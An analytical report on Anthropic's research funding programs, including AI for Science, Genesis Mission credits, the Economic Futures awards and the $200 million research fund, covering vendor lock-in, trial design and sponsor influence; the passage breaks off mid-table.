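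It isn't clear how much of this is money. Anthropic's *Partnerships*, a list of its agreements, gives the total and the period but doesn't divide the sum between credits, training and technical support. The best clue is the White House announcement of the same day, which covered 11 companies that committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Most of Anthropic's share is therefore probably use of Claude, counted at face value, and training and support make up some of the rest. The commitment would cost Anthropic a good deal less than $150 million if it has spare computing capacity.

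The government chooses which research projects the mission funds. In July, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reported nearly 300 winners, chosen from applications from all 50 states. GovConWire puts the number at 278, of which universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The department chose 18 more in October, and its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a total of 297 for the first year.

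These awards are public money, and winning one doesn't necessarily bring Claude credits. If Anthropic's commitment also went to the 297 projects in equal shares, each would get about $505,000 over the three years. The actual division will surely be uneven, because a team designing reactor parts may need Claude much less than one reading millions of old laboratory reports.

If the department also decides who gets the credits, Anthropic will have much less control than it has over AI for Science. But a public agency has its own priorities. The mission's priorities include national security, and some of its challenges concern weapons design.

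Companies can influence the program even when officials make the final choice. Wilkinson reported that large teams applying to a $293 million funding round had to include a private-sector partner. Companies led few of the first 278 projects, but more companies took part than universities, laboratories or any other type of organisation.

### Twenty partners in October

On October 28, Anthropic announced that it had expanded AI for Science to 20 partners around the world. It sorted them into three groups: science funders and societies, institutions, and research projects and initiatives. Anthropic said it had begun forming such partnerships over the past year, so some of the 20 probably predate the announcement.

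When Anthropic supports a research project, it chooses who receives the support. An institution can usually make some of the decisions itself, as ANU did with its courses, and a funder could have the most freedom. For example, a medical foundation that received $1 million in credits might add $20,000 of Claude use to each of 50 cash grants and have its usual panel of scientists choose the winners. Anthropic would have chosen the foundation but wouldn't need to read the proposals.

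This arrangement would solve two problems with the individual awards. The foundation's cash could pay for the staff and laboratory supplies that credits can't cover, and its panel would probably know more about a narrow field than Anthropic's reviewers do. But applicants might add Claude to a project that doesn't need it because they suspect the foundation wants its credits used. A foundation could largely prevent this by choosing the winners first and offering credits afterwards.

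### Dependence on one supplier

All these agreements raise the worry that an institution will come to depend on Claude and then have to accept whatever Anthropic charges. *Anthropic Lands Major Research Partnerships with Allen Institute and HHMI*, a report on the February agreements by the cryptocurrency site Blockchain.News, argued that switching to another model becomes expensive once labs build Claude into their experiments, and called this a "strategic moat" for Anthropic. The report offered no evidence that this had happened to any lab, but the argument is reasonable, and Anthropic itself wrote that the partnerships would put Claude "at the center of scientific experimentation".

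How hard it would be for a lab to switch from Claude depends on how the lab uses it. If Claude writes a program that counts cells in photographs, the lab owns ordinary code that will still run after the subscription ends. An agent that uses Claude to identify each cell's type will stop working without Claude or a replacement model. To switch, the lab would have to rewrite the agent's instructions, reconnect its databases and check the new model against human experts.

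That check may take only about two working weeks, since an expert who spends one minute on each of 5,000 cells needs about 83 hours. Most labs could manage this once, but an institute with 40 such agents would need 80 weeks of experts' time and might reasonably decide to keep paying Anthropic. If it switched models, it would also have to decide whether to relabel its old data, since the two models may classify some cells differently.

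The terms of AI for Science give recipients little protection if the support ends. Under the official rules, Anthropic can cancel or change the program at any time, and recipients give up any claim over this. The rules limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000 or the value of the credits, whichever is less. A large institute may have negotiated better terms, but a single lab is unlikely to have had the chance.

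Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the worry directly. In February the company said it valued researchers' autonomy and that Claude should support scientists' judgment rather than replace it. It also promises not to train its models on the data of labs that use the free seats. These assurances about decisions and data are useful, but a lab could have both and still find it hard to leave.

The partners have partly answered the concern about dependence. ANU said it would "continue to work with a range of partners", and HHMI's collaboration with Anthropic is only one part of an AI program the institute announced in 2024. At the Allen Institute, many researchers were already using Claude Code before the partnership, according to Grace Huynh, who leads its AI applications. So some of the dependence came from scientists choosing a tool they liked, and it would probably have grown without an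 agreement.

The Genesis Mission is the least exposed as a whole, because it has several suppliers. OpenAI committed $200 million in October, and Google Cloud (2026) had announced $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits for the mission's researchers. But individual teams may not have that choice, and a group that receives only Claude credits will naturally build its software around Claude.

Government users may get a discount once their free credits end. On October 27, Anthropic announced 40% off for government partners through the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies. The discount softens the loss of free credits and also makes staying with Anthropic more attractive.

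Labs can partly protect themselves. They can give repetitive steps to conventional programs, as Luebbert's team did with its virus searches. They can also keep a set of questions with known answers and test a rival model on it every few months, at their own expense.

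## The Economic Futures research awards of 2025

Economists could apply to Anthropic for cash as well as credits. On June 27, 2025, Anthropic (2025) launched the Economic Futures Program. The company offered grants for research on AI's economic effects, planned conferences on how governments might respond, and promised more data from the Anthropic Economic Index, its published series on how people use Claude.

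Dario Amodei had recently predicted that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, Albergotti (2025) contrasted this with a statement by Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, that OpenAI had seen no evidence of businesses replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Lightcap was describing mid-2025 and Amodei the years up to 2030, so the two claims didn't quite conflict. A six-month study couldn't settle whether Amodei was right about 2030, but it might show whether these job losses had begun.

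Amodei was still giving warnings in June 2026, when he wrote that he wasn't trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted governments and companies to have the best chance to adapt, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*.

### How the Index works

Anthropic (2025) started the Index in February 2025 with an analysis of anonymised conversations from its chat website. Claude sorts the conversations, so employees don't have to read them. It matches each one to the closest task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. A request to find an error in a payroll spreadsheet, for example, would match one of a payroll clerk's tasks.

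Claude also labels how the person used it. Anthropic calls the use automation when the user hands over a whole task, and augmentation when the user and Claude work through it together. The company publishes the totals but not the conversations.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* of September (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added business use through the API and a comparison of countries. The comparison divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 3% of the use and 1% of that population scores 3. The fifth report covers usage in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*.

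The Index measures use of Claude and can't show by itself what happens to jobs. If bookkeepers' tasks take up a growing share of conversations, bookkeepers may be losing work or getting more done. A question about a contract could come from a lawyer, a law student or a tenant. The Index also leaves out use of rival models, and Claude is unusually popular with programmers.

A researcher therefore has to combine the Index with other records. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy programs and partnerships, suggested data from LinkedIn and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. When Albergotti asked how current statistics could reveal much about future AI, Heck replied that people had already adopted AI widely enough for some effects to show up, and that researchers could develop ways of measuring the effects before the biggest changes arrived. Her second answer seems better, because an economist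 can rerun a good method every year as the models improve.

### The terms of the awards

Anthropic offered $10,000 to $50,000 in cash, $5,000 in API credits and advice on analysing Index data. Recipients could spend the cash on data, research assistants and other direct costs. They had to be able to complete the research within six months, and Anthropic asked them to present and share their findings within six months of receiving the money. A talk to a small audience might have satisfied this requirement, which AI for Science does not have.

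A $50,000 award could pay for a decent small study. An economist might spend $16,000 surveying 2,000 office workers at $8 each, and $15,600 employing an assistant at $30 an hour for 20 hours a week over six months. She would have $18,400 left to buy a collection of job advertisements.

She could use the credits to have Claude sort the advertisements, for instance by how much experience each employer wants. Suppose each call sends 1,000 tokens and gets 50 back. At the prices of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable public model when the program opened, a call costs just under two cents. The $5,000 in credits would cover about 267,000 advertisements, or twice as many if she sent them in batches, which is generous for a study like this.

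Time probably limited the research more than money did. Six months is long enough to run a survey or analyse existing records, but not to retrain unemployed people and check a year later whether they have found better jobs. Economics journals tend to take far longer than six months to review a paper, so recipients would mostly have had to share their results before peer review. Anthropic accepted this because it wanted to give policymakers evidence quickly.

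### The questions and the applicants

Some of the questions Anthropic invited were about the current economy. It asked how quickly AI creates jobs compared with how quickly it displaces them, which workers move successfully into new occupations, and which human skills will keep their value. It also asked why capable AI might not raise measured productivity, and whether AI lets individuals compete with larger organisations.

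Anthropic also asked how taxes should change if AI makes capital more productive relative to labour, and how governments could stay solvent. It asked what mix of retraining, income support and job matching would most help displaced workers, and how AI might help developing economies.

Several questions presupposed a good outcome, such as how to "accelerate beneficial adoption" and which regulatory reforms would "unleash" AI's potential for growth. The list had nothing on competition between AI companies, for example whether a few of them could raise prices once other businesses depended on their models. Anthropic did say it welcomed proposals on other subjects.

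Anthropic encouraged applications from data scientists and from economists with strong quantitative backgrounds, including academics and PhD students. A sociologist planning to interview laid-off workers would have been a less obvious fit, though Anthropic listed "novel data collection" among the methods it would fund. The awards were unusually attractive to PhD students, few of whom ever control a $50,000 research budget.

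### Selection and the likely total

Anthropic's in-house economic experts planned to award 20 to 50 grants to researchers around the world, according to Albergotti. Anthropic accepted applications on a rolling basis and expected to issue the first awards in mid-August, about seven weeks after the launch, which is fast for a research funder. It described the work it wanted but didn't explain how it would rank good proposals, and it named no outside reviewers.

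The planned number of awards implies these totals:

| | 20 awards | 50 awards |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, at $10,000 each | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Cash, at $50,000 each | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| API credits, at $5,000 each | $100,000 | $250,000 |

So the awards would have cost at most $2.75 million, counting the credits at face value, and possibly as little as $300,000.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic committed $10 million to the wider program. That could pay for about 180 awards of the largest size, but the money also had to cover policy work and more conferences. The company gave no breakdown, so the total doesn't establish whether Anthropic made more than 50 awards.

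SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI* (2025) compared the program with OpenAI's NextGenAI, which had begun four months earlier. OpenAI promised academics $50 million in funding, computing and credits and had 15 partner institutions, an average of about $3.3 million each. Anthropic's awards were far smaller, but researchers could apply without belonging to an institution the company had already chosen.

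Heck said she wanted the program to be as "politically agnostic" as possible and to fund researchers with a range of ideological backgrounds. Outsiders can't check whether the research awards met these goals without knowing who received them. The conferences are easier to judge because Anthropic published many of the contributors' names and ideas.

### The symposia in Washington and London

Anthropic held its first two symposia with Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy in Washington and the London School of Economics (LSE), through its Data Science Institute. Anyone working on policy could submit a brief of two or three pages. Anthropic wanted ideas that a government or organisation could adopt within 18 months. It paid the chosen participants a fee and covered their travel and accommodation.

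The half-day Washington event took place in September 2025. Amodei opened it by calling for urgent thought about how to share the wealth AI creates, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *McCourt and Anthropic explore the promise and uncertainty posed by AI’s impacts*. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, then discussed jobs, energy and geopolitics with the economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Andreas Kern, who teaches at the McCourt School, explained how AI could help central banks spot trouble in the banking system early.

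A month later, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) set out nine groups of policy ideas, arranged by how badly AI might disrupt the economy. Most of the ideas came from symposium participants, independent researchers and members of the advisory council.

Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, proposed a policy for almost any scenario: paying US employers $10,000 a year per trainee, funded from existing higher education subsidies. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that the US tax code favours machines over people. A business can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately, but faces many restrictions on deducting the cost of training staff.

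For moderate disruption, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a program for workers who lose their jobs to automation. Its initial budget of about $700 million a year would provide $7,000 each for 100,000 people but only $700 each for a million, so they included ways to expand the program as more workers lose their jobs.

Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek, economists at the University of Virginia, proposed studying several taxes on AI, including one on the tokens that companies sell. A 5% token tax would add $1 to a $20 charge for a million tokens of Claude's output if Anthropic passed all of it on to customers. Lockwood and Korinek think such a tax could work while people are still the economy's main consumers. If AI systems came to use much of the economy's resources, a tax on computing hardware might work better. It would discourage some investment, but governments might have few other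 ways left to collect a share of AI's gains.

Anthropic wrote that these taxes deserve serious study "even though they would directly impact Anthropic's revenue and profitability." This is some evidence that the company was willing to publicise ideas against its interests, but much weaker evidence that it would accept the taxes, since the post also warned that the proposals weren't necessarily Anthropic's positions. The nine groups also included faster permits for data centres and power lines, which Anthropic had long advocated and would benefit from.

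The proposals for responding to the fastest disruption were the most ambitious. They included national funds that own stakes in AI companies, a value-added tax for the United States, and a low annual tax on business wealth, which the tax expert David Gamage suggested as a complement to income tax. The contributors came from different political camps, as Heck had wanted.

Anthropic's *Economic Futures Symposium proposals* calls some contributors "Symposium awardees". That award recognized a policy brief and was not a research grant, so the label alone doesn't show that any of them received a research award.

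At the London symposium on November 5, Anthropic also launched the program's European branch and said it would give grants and credits to researchers in the UK and the EU. It had described the awards as global from the start, so the launch was probably meant more to encourage Europeans to apply than to change who was eligible. The company also promised more detailed data on European use of Claude. Its early findings included heavy use in Germany for repairing and calibrating equipment, and use in France for information about dining, shopping and nightlife at four times the global average.

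Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, presented the Index in London. Other speakers included the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy and Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, according to LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities needed to maximise AI’s economic* (2025). The day ended with roundtables on automation and the labour market, on taxes and social insurance, and on whether governments can measure what AI is doing.

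### The missing recipients and results

No list of research award recipients, count of the awards, or finished study crediting one has been found. Some results should exist by now. If Anthropic issued the first awards in mid-August 2025, their findings were due by mid-February 2026, and findings from an award made in January 2026 would have been due in July.

Recipients may still become known as they publish, since the American Economic Association's journals require authors to disclose who funded their work. The published terms don't mention any right for Anthropic to review or block findings, so recipients were apparently free to report results unfavorable to the company, though it isn't yet possible to tell whether any did.

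Some relevant evidence appeared while the program was running, but it came from other sources, including Anthropic's own staff. The fourth Index report, from January 2026, drew on a sample of 2 million conversations and found that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs rather than putting them out of work, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Axios pointed out that this is somewhat at odds with Amodei's forecast. However, Anthropic had reported in October that users were increasingly handing whole tasks to Claude. Both findings can be true if automation is growing from a low starting point.

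In *Labor market impacts*, Anthropic's economists also looked directly at employment and found limited evidence that AI had affected it so far. The paper is sensibly cautious about forecasts, including those based on exposure to a new technology or trend. A prominent earlier study had judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily.

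*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford University paper from August 2025, reported a more worrying result. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used payroll records for millions of US workers to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the others. For example, a 6% fall in the exposed occupations and 8% growth elsewhere would produce that result (0.94 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.87).

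The comparison with other occupations helps rule out a general slump, which would hurt both groups. The pattern could still reflect cutbacks at technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, because programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI. The researchers therefore compared workers within the same companies and repeated the analysis without technology firms, and the pattern remained.

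They also used the Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. The falls in employment were concentrated in the first group. That finding is uncomfortable for Anthropic, which sells automation and supplied some of the data. The study can't have come from one of the awards, because it appeared too soon after the first ones were due. It mainly shows that economists could do useful work with the Index without a grant, because Anthropic publishes the data.

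Anthropic made a separate agreement with the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, whose economists were to work with Anthropic staff on better methods for studying AI's economic effects. Like the agreements with scientific institutes, it gave selected researchers a closer relationship with the company than an individual award would.

### Anthropic's verdict on small grants

Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (July 2026) acknowledged that the company had found it hard to expand its capacity to manage many small grants at once. It also said that Anthropic had always thought large outside projects important, so the administrative burden wasn't the only reason for the change.

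The difficulty is plausible because someone has to read each proposal, agree terms with the recipient, send the money, advise on the data and ask for the results. Most of this takes about as long for a $20,000 award as for a $200,000 one. If each award took 25 hours of staff time, 50 awards would take 1,250 hours, or more than seven months of one person's work. At that rate, giving away $200 million in awards of $50,000 would mean 4,000 awards and 100,000 hours, about a year's work for 50 people.

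AI for Science has supported hundreds of small projects, apparently without the same complaint. Credits are probably easier to manage than cash, since Anthropic only has to add them to an account. The program also doesn't ask recipients to deliver findings by a deadline. An economist who needs help interpreting the Index takes far more staff time.

The $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund won't directly support anything below $1 million, which is 20 times the largest award of 2025, and it won't consider people who apply in a personal capacity. PhD students with $15,000 budgets, whom Anthropic had encouraged to apply a year earlier, now have to look elsewhere. This is a loss, because cheap studies can show which ideas deserve an expensive trial. Anthropic said it was interested in partners that could scale up programs of effective small pilots, so some small projects might still get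 money through another organisation.

Anthropic no longer accepts applications for the 2025 awards, and Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page now describes only the new fund.

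## The $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic committed $200 million to the Economic Futures Research Fund, 20 times what it had set aside for the whole Economic Futures Program the previous autumn. The 2025 awards were mainly for measuring AI's effects on the economy, while the fund is for testing what governments and employers could do about those effects, often by trying a policy on some people and comparing them with others.

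Anthropic announced the fund in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which also included two sets of policy proposals, one on the safety of advanced AI and one on jobs. The company promised another $150 million for a fellowship program for people early in their careers. It wrote that it was willing to help fund the responses it recommended, even those that private firms don't normally pay for.

Amodei described political institutions as slow in an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed better data on job losses and incentives for employers to keep their staff. He thought governments might need a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains would fund it.

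Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) led with the tax, as did the headline of Huamani's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* (2026), an Associated Press report that Fortune carried. The latter headline was a little strong, because Amodei tied the tax to a future that may not arrive and Anthropic's own proposals stopped short of recommending one. Huamani also noted that few details of the fund were available that day.

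### The Economic Policy Framework

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) sets out what the US government should do at three levels of disruption, with the unemployment rate, then 4.3%, as the main trigger. At every level, Anthropic wants better statistics, a small government unit to track AI's effects, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance. It also wants AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their models and what happens to workers.

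The first level is about 5% unemployment, where the overall rate looks normal but people have to change jobs more often. Anthropic's main proposal for this level is an investment account for every American. The federal government already puts money into accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend these accounts to young adults and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and would allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies as well as index funds. Other proposals include tax credits for firms that retrain staff instead of dismissing them, and wage insurance. If a bookkeeper lost a $60,000 job and took one at $45,000, wage insurance might pay her half the difference, $7,500 a year, for two years.

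If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support automatic extensions of unemployment insurance and monthly payments to people who had used up their benefits. It would also support regulation to slow the replacement of workers, provided the rules applied to every firm.

The third level is unemployment above any historical peak. Anthropic isn't ready to recommend specific policies for it, but lists candidates including a basic income, taxes on AI use, a national investment fund and part-ownership of AI companies by workers.

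Anthropic warns that some measures meant for a short slump could do harm if demand for labour stayed low, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job. This makes the fund's trials harder to interpret, since a retention tax credit might work well in 2028 but be the wrong policy ten years later.

### The five research priorities

On July 22, six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic published a research agenda with five priorities.

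The first is AI in the workplace. One suggested experiment would compare AI systems that workers helped design with systems that managers imposed. Researchers would probably assign whole teams randomly, since colleagues in the same office share tips. They could measure output, skills, pay and resignations to find out who gains from the AI. If output per worker rose by 10% and wages by 2%, most of the gain would have gone to someone other than the workers, such as the owners or customers.

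For people who have to change jobs, Anthropic suggests a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands selected training and job placement programs. Some training programs tied to particular industries have raised incomes, but they were often small. A program that grew from 500 places to 20,000 in a few months would have to find new teachers and many more employers with vacancies. The drill would measure how fast the places opened, how many people found work, and whether they earned as much as graduates of the original program.

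The third priority, income support, includes long pilots of unconditional payments that people can live on. Anthropic wants these pilots to measure spending, wellbeing, family stability, child development, civic participation and how people use their time, as well as how much they work. Paying one person $2,000 a month for five years would cost $120,000, so $30 million would cover 250 people and leave nothing for the research.

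One precedent is a study by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund. It gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The larger payments alone came to $36 million. People who received them worked a little over an hour less per week on average than the comparison group.

Under the fourth priority, worker stakes in AI-driven growth, the fund could pay for randomized trials of the investment accounts. For example, a trial could compare withdrawal rules and measure whether people who can take money out early use it to retrain or move. A trial lasting a few years couldn't show much about wealth, because a $1,000 account growing 5% a year would hold about $1,280 after five years, compared with $2,410 after 18. Anthropic concedes that the accounts grow too slowly to compensate people who lose their jobs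 soon.

The last priority is public investment, such as paying people to work in schools, libraries, parks and community health. Anthropic wants policymakers to be able to compare this spending with simply giving people money. One of its suggestions is a guaranteed-jobs pilot for people who have lost their jobs or been out of work for a long time.

### How a guaranteed-jobs trial might work

Suppose a university wins $30 million for a one-year program. It recruits 1,200 people who have been unemployed for at least six months and randomly assigns them to three groups. It offers 300 a public service job for 35 hours a week at $20 an hour, or $36,400 a year. Another 300 receive the same amount in cash without having to work. The remaining 600 get neither. With supervisors, equipment and payroll taxes, each job might cost $50,000.

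- Jobs: 300 × $50,000 = $15 million
- Cash: 300 × $36,400 = $10.9 million
- Left for staff, surveys and data: $4.1 million

The cash group is there because a job provides both income and work. If people in the jobs group were healthier than those who got nothing, the money alone might explain it. A difference between the jobs group and the cash group would have to come from the work.

During the year, the researchers would survey everyone about their health, wellbeing and finances, and measure the services the workers provided, such as extra library hours. A year after the program ended, they would check wage records to see who had an ordinary job. In a hypothetical result, 48% of the jobs group would have one, compared with 42% of the cash group and 40% of those who got neither.

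The jobs group is then 8 percentage points ahead of the people who got nothing. Allowing for chance as in an uplift trial, the true difference is probably between 1 and 15 points. The jobs group leads the cash group by 6 points, with a range from −2 to 14. So the researchers could be fairly confident that the program beat doing nothing, but they couldn't tell whether it beat handing out the same money, which is the comparison Anthropic most wants for policymakers. With four times as many people, the second range would narrow to between 2 and 10 points, but the jobs and cash would cost about $104 million, more than half the fund.

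The trial's main weakness, which a bigger sample wouldn't fix, is that it would take place in a different economy from one in which AI has displaced many workers. When unemployment is near 4%, people who have been out of work for six months often have particular difficulties, such as poor health or a criminal record. The people AI displaces might be accountants with 20 years of experience, looking for work alongside thousands of others. A job guarantee could help them much more than it helped the trial's participants, because there would be few other vacancies, or much less, because a year of working in a park might not help them return to anything like their old career.

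Participants would also know that the jobs end after a year. Someone with a permanent guarantee might turn down a bad private job that a participant in the trial would accept.

A third difficulty is that the program could take work from people outside it. A library that gets a free assistant may not hire the paid one it had planned to, and comparing participants would not reveal that loss. Researchers could randomly choose which towns get the program and measure employment in all of them. But 20 towns is a very small sample, and one factory closure could hide the program's effect.

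A trial also cannot show what happens when taxpayers have to fund the policy. A million guaranteed jobs at $50,000 each would cost $50 billion a year.

Anthropic partly accepts this, and says it will fund creative pilots on questions where randomized trials alone might add only a little. A pilot can be bolder and quicker to set up, but its results are harder to interpret if it has no comparison group.

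### How many projects, and whose

Above its $1 million minimum, Anthropic plans to fund mostly projects of $5 million to $30 million, and more for exceptional ones. At those sizes, $200 million doesn't go very far:

| Size of each award | Projects the fund could support |
|---|---|
| $30 million | about 7 |
| $10 million | 20 |
| $5 million | 40 |
| $1 million (the minimum) | 200 |

The fund will therefore probably support about 7 to 40 projects. For example, two awards of $30 million, eight of $10 million and twelve of $5 million would make 22 projects, or four or five per priority on average. This is enough to test some ideas well, but not to repeat many of the trials in a second place, which is often how economists discover that a result depended on local conditions.

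Anthropic does not say over what period it will spend the money. API credits do not appear in the agenda, and income pilots have to pay participants in cash, so most of the fund is presumably cash.

Universities, research institutes, policy research organisations and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments can apply from any country. Government agencies and companies aren't listed as eligible, although many of the suggested studies depend on them. Only lawmakers can change who qualifies for unemployment insurance or create a tax credit. To test such a policy, a university would have to persuade a state to take part, which could easily take longer than designing the trial, or imitate the policy with private money, such as by paying employers a grant equal to the credit.

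An individual academic can lead a project, but only through her institution. A $300,000 experiment is below the minimum, so she would have to expand it, join someone else's larger trial, or find an organisation that bundles small pilots into one proposal. Each option gives someone else a say in her research. Bundling ten experiments of that size would bring the total to $3 million, well above the minimum.

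Smaller institutions also have a practical problem, because a trial that pays thousands of people needs ethics approval, secure storage for their records, staff in several cities and an office that can account for millions of dollars. Large universities and specialist research organisations already have most of this, while a small college would have to build it before it could apply credibly. Universities in poorer countries may face the same barrier, despite Anthropic's promise that the fund is global.

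Groups below the minimum have a few other options. One is Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, which funds American projects on AI and has labour and the economy as one of its three subjects. Humanity AI, an initiative led by ten philanthropies, is offering $10 million in total, as much as two of the smaller typical projects at Anthropic's fund. It wants the affected communities to set the agenda, so the call would suit a union or a workers' centre better than an economist analysing a dataset.

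### Early results

Anthropic is looking for partners who will publish what they learn at key milestones instead of waiting until the end, reasoning that an early signal may be more useful than an answer that comes too late. That is sensible when a five-year trial could outlast several generations of AI models.

Early results are also more likely to mislead. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none. If they analyse the data five times as it comes in and apply the usual test each time, the risk of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. They can prevent this by setting a stricter standard for the early analyses and announcing in advance which result will count as the main one. It is harder to stop a politician from quoting the first encouraging figure, or participants from reading about their own trial and changing what they do.

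### Reviewers, timetable and awards

In the agenda, Anthropic doesn't name reviewers, explain how it will score proposals, or give a deadline or decision date. It also doesn't specify what influence it keeps over a trial's design or the publication of its results. It refers applicants to a separate request for proposals.

The fund's credibility depends heavily on its publication terms. A funder that can comment on a draft for 30 days does little harm, but if it can delay or block the paper, readers have to wonder which results they never saw. Influence over the design is harder to detect, because a funder can make a policy look good by asking for a short follow-up or an outcome that is easy to achieve. Anthropic's insistence on early public sharing is a good sign, since a grantee that has published its first-year results can't quietly abandon the trial in the third year, but it doesn't guarantee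 that Anthropic will stay out of the analysis.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced any awards yet. In late November 2026, its page for the fund described the five priorities but listed no recipients, and the company doesn't appear to have named the first pilot, which it said in June it would discuss "soon". Four months is a short time to invite and review proposals and sign contracts for trials of this size, so the lack of announcements isn't a bad sign in itself. But even a two-year trial that begins in spring 2027 won't finish until 2029, a year before the end of the period in which Amodei expected AI to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

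### Testing the sponsor's own proposals

Anthropic says openly that the fund will study interventions from its Economic Policy Framework, along with other open questions. The overlap is large:

| Proposal in the framework | Related study in the agenda | Existing evidence, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credits for keeping workers | Evaluations of the credits | Can save jobs in a slump, but may prop up weak firms and attract fraud |
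| Training tied to employers | Rapid expansion across a state | Mixed for government retraining, good for some industry programs |
| AI tools for matching people to jobs | Evaluations of new matching tools | Modest effects on finding work |
| Wage insurance | Combining it with unemployment insurance | Encouraging in the US, less so in Canada and Germany |
| Longer unemployment insurance | Automatic extensions by industry or occupation | Did little to discourage job searches in the last two US downturns |
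| Investment accounts for everyone | Randomized trials of account design | Little direct precedent at scale |

The best argument for this arrangement is that Anthropic would otherwise be promoting the same policies without testing them. Companies often publish policy proposals but rarely pay for research that might show the proposals don't work. Anthropic also cited evidence against several of its own ideas and promised to revise them as more came in. Most of the ideas are much older than the company, and economists would want to test wage insurance whoever had recommended it. Governments seldom pay for trials of crisis policies before the crisis happens, when there is still time to run them.

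Some of the proposals would also cost Anthropic money, as would some of the tax ideas it published in 2025. The research topics on the agenda include taxes on computing power and automation, and who would end up bearing the cost of taxes on AI.

However, Anthropic can influence the evidence by choosing which projects to fund, as it could in the 2024 call. It wrote the list of policies and has said that projects matching its priorities are more likely to win funding. A trial of retention credits, for example, normally compares them with doing nothing. If the credits work better, policymakers have evidence for a policy on Anthropic's list but none about untested alternatives.

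In the framework, Anthropic supports regulation to slow job losses if unemployment reaches about 10%, but the agenda includes no study of such rules, apart from an interest in how taxes would affect the adoption of AI. This may be only because the rules would be hard to test in a trial. The agenda also omits competition between AI companies, as did the 2025 questions. OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange request for proposals* invites work on market concentration, dependence on platforms and barriers to new firms, so an AI company can evidently ask about this. Anthropic welcomes ambitious proposals outside its priorities, and an award on either subject would be a good answer to the criticism.

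The investment accounts are the most awkward case. When Anthropic proposed letting them hold shares in AI companies, it was preparing to sell its own shares to the public. If the accounts bought such shares on the market, they would add to demand and help existing shareholders. If AI companies donated the shares, existing shareholders would bear the cost. The framework allows both. A trial showing that people like owning AI shares could support either version, so researchers studying the accounts should probably state which one they are testing.

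Little criticism of the fund itself has been published. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, O'Connor (2026), a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, asked how the offer would harm the "funding-starved" social sciences. The shortage of money makes her question more pressing, because a department that has just lost its government grants is less able to turn down a funder than one with several others, and may plan its next five years around whatever Anthropic wants to know.

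Other critics have raised general concerns about industry's influence and motives, though not about this fund. *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, urges researchers to demand more openness from colleagues about conflicts of interest from industry funding, and to encourage research independent of industry. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026), an opinion piece from four months before the fund, called it "basic prudence" to look coldly at the motives of those who lobby hardest on AI. The disclosure that the essay calls for is easier to achieve than the independence, since few other funders are offering $30 million for a single trial of this kind.

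When Anthropic launched the original program in 2025, Sarah Heck told TechCrunch that it was important not to have "predetermined outcomes" (republished in BusinessGhana's *As job losses loom, Anthropic launches program to track AI's economic fallout*). Anthropic now has its own economic framework, which it lacked then, so a disappointing trial would embarrass the company more than it would have a year earlier.

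Anthropic could reduce the suspicion cheaply by having outside economists choose the winners, publishing the grant contracts, and requiring every team to register its main outcome before the trial starts. It could also pay a second team to reanalyse the data from the largest trials. Even a $200,000 reanalysis would add only 1% to the cost of a $20 million project.

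## How far the funding followed Anthropic's own interests

Anthropic's published terms seldom let it tell researchers what to conclude, but a funder can also steer research by choosing the topics and the people, funding the work with its own product, or controlling the data and what researchers may publish. Anthropic's programs differ a lot in these respects.

| Program | Topics | People | Payment | Data and publication |
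|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 evaluations call | Anthropic's list | Anthropic's staff choose | Not specified | Builders could distribute or sell their tests |
| AI for Science | Broad, but mostly biology until August 2026 | Anthropic's staff choose most winners | Claude credits | No right to block papers, no duty to publish |
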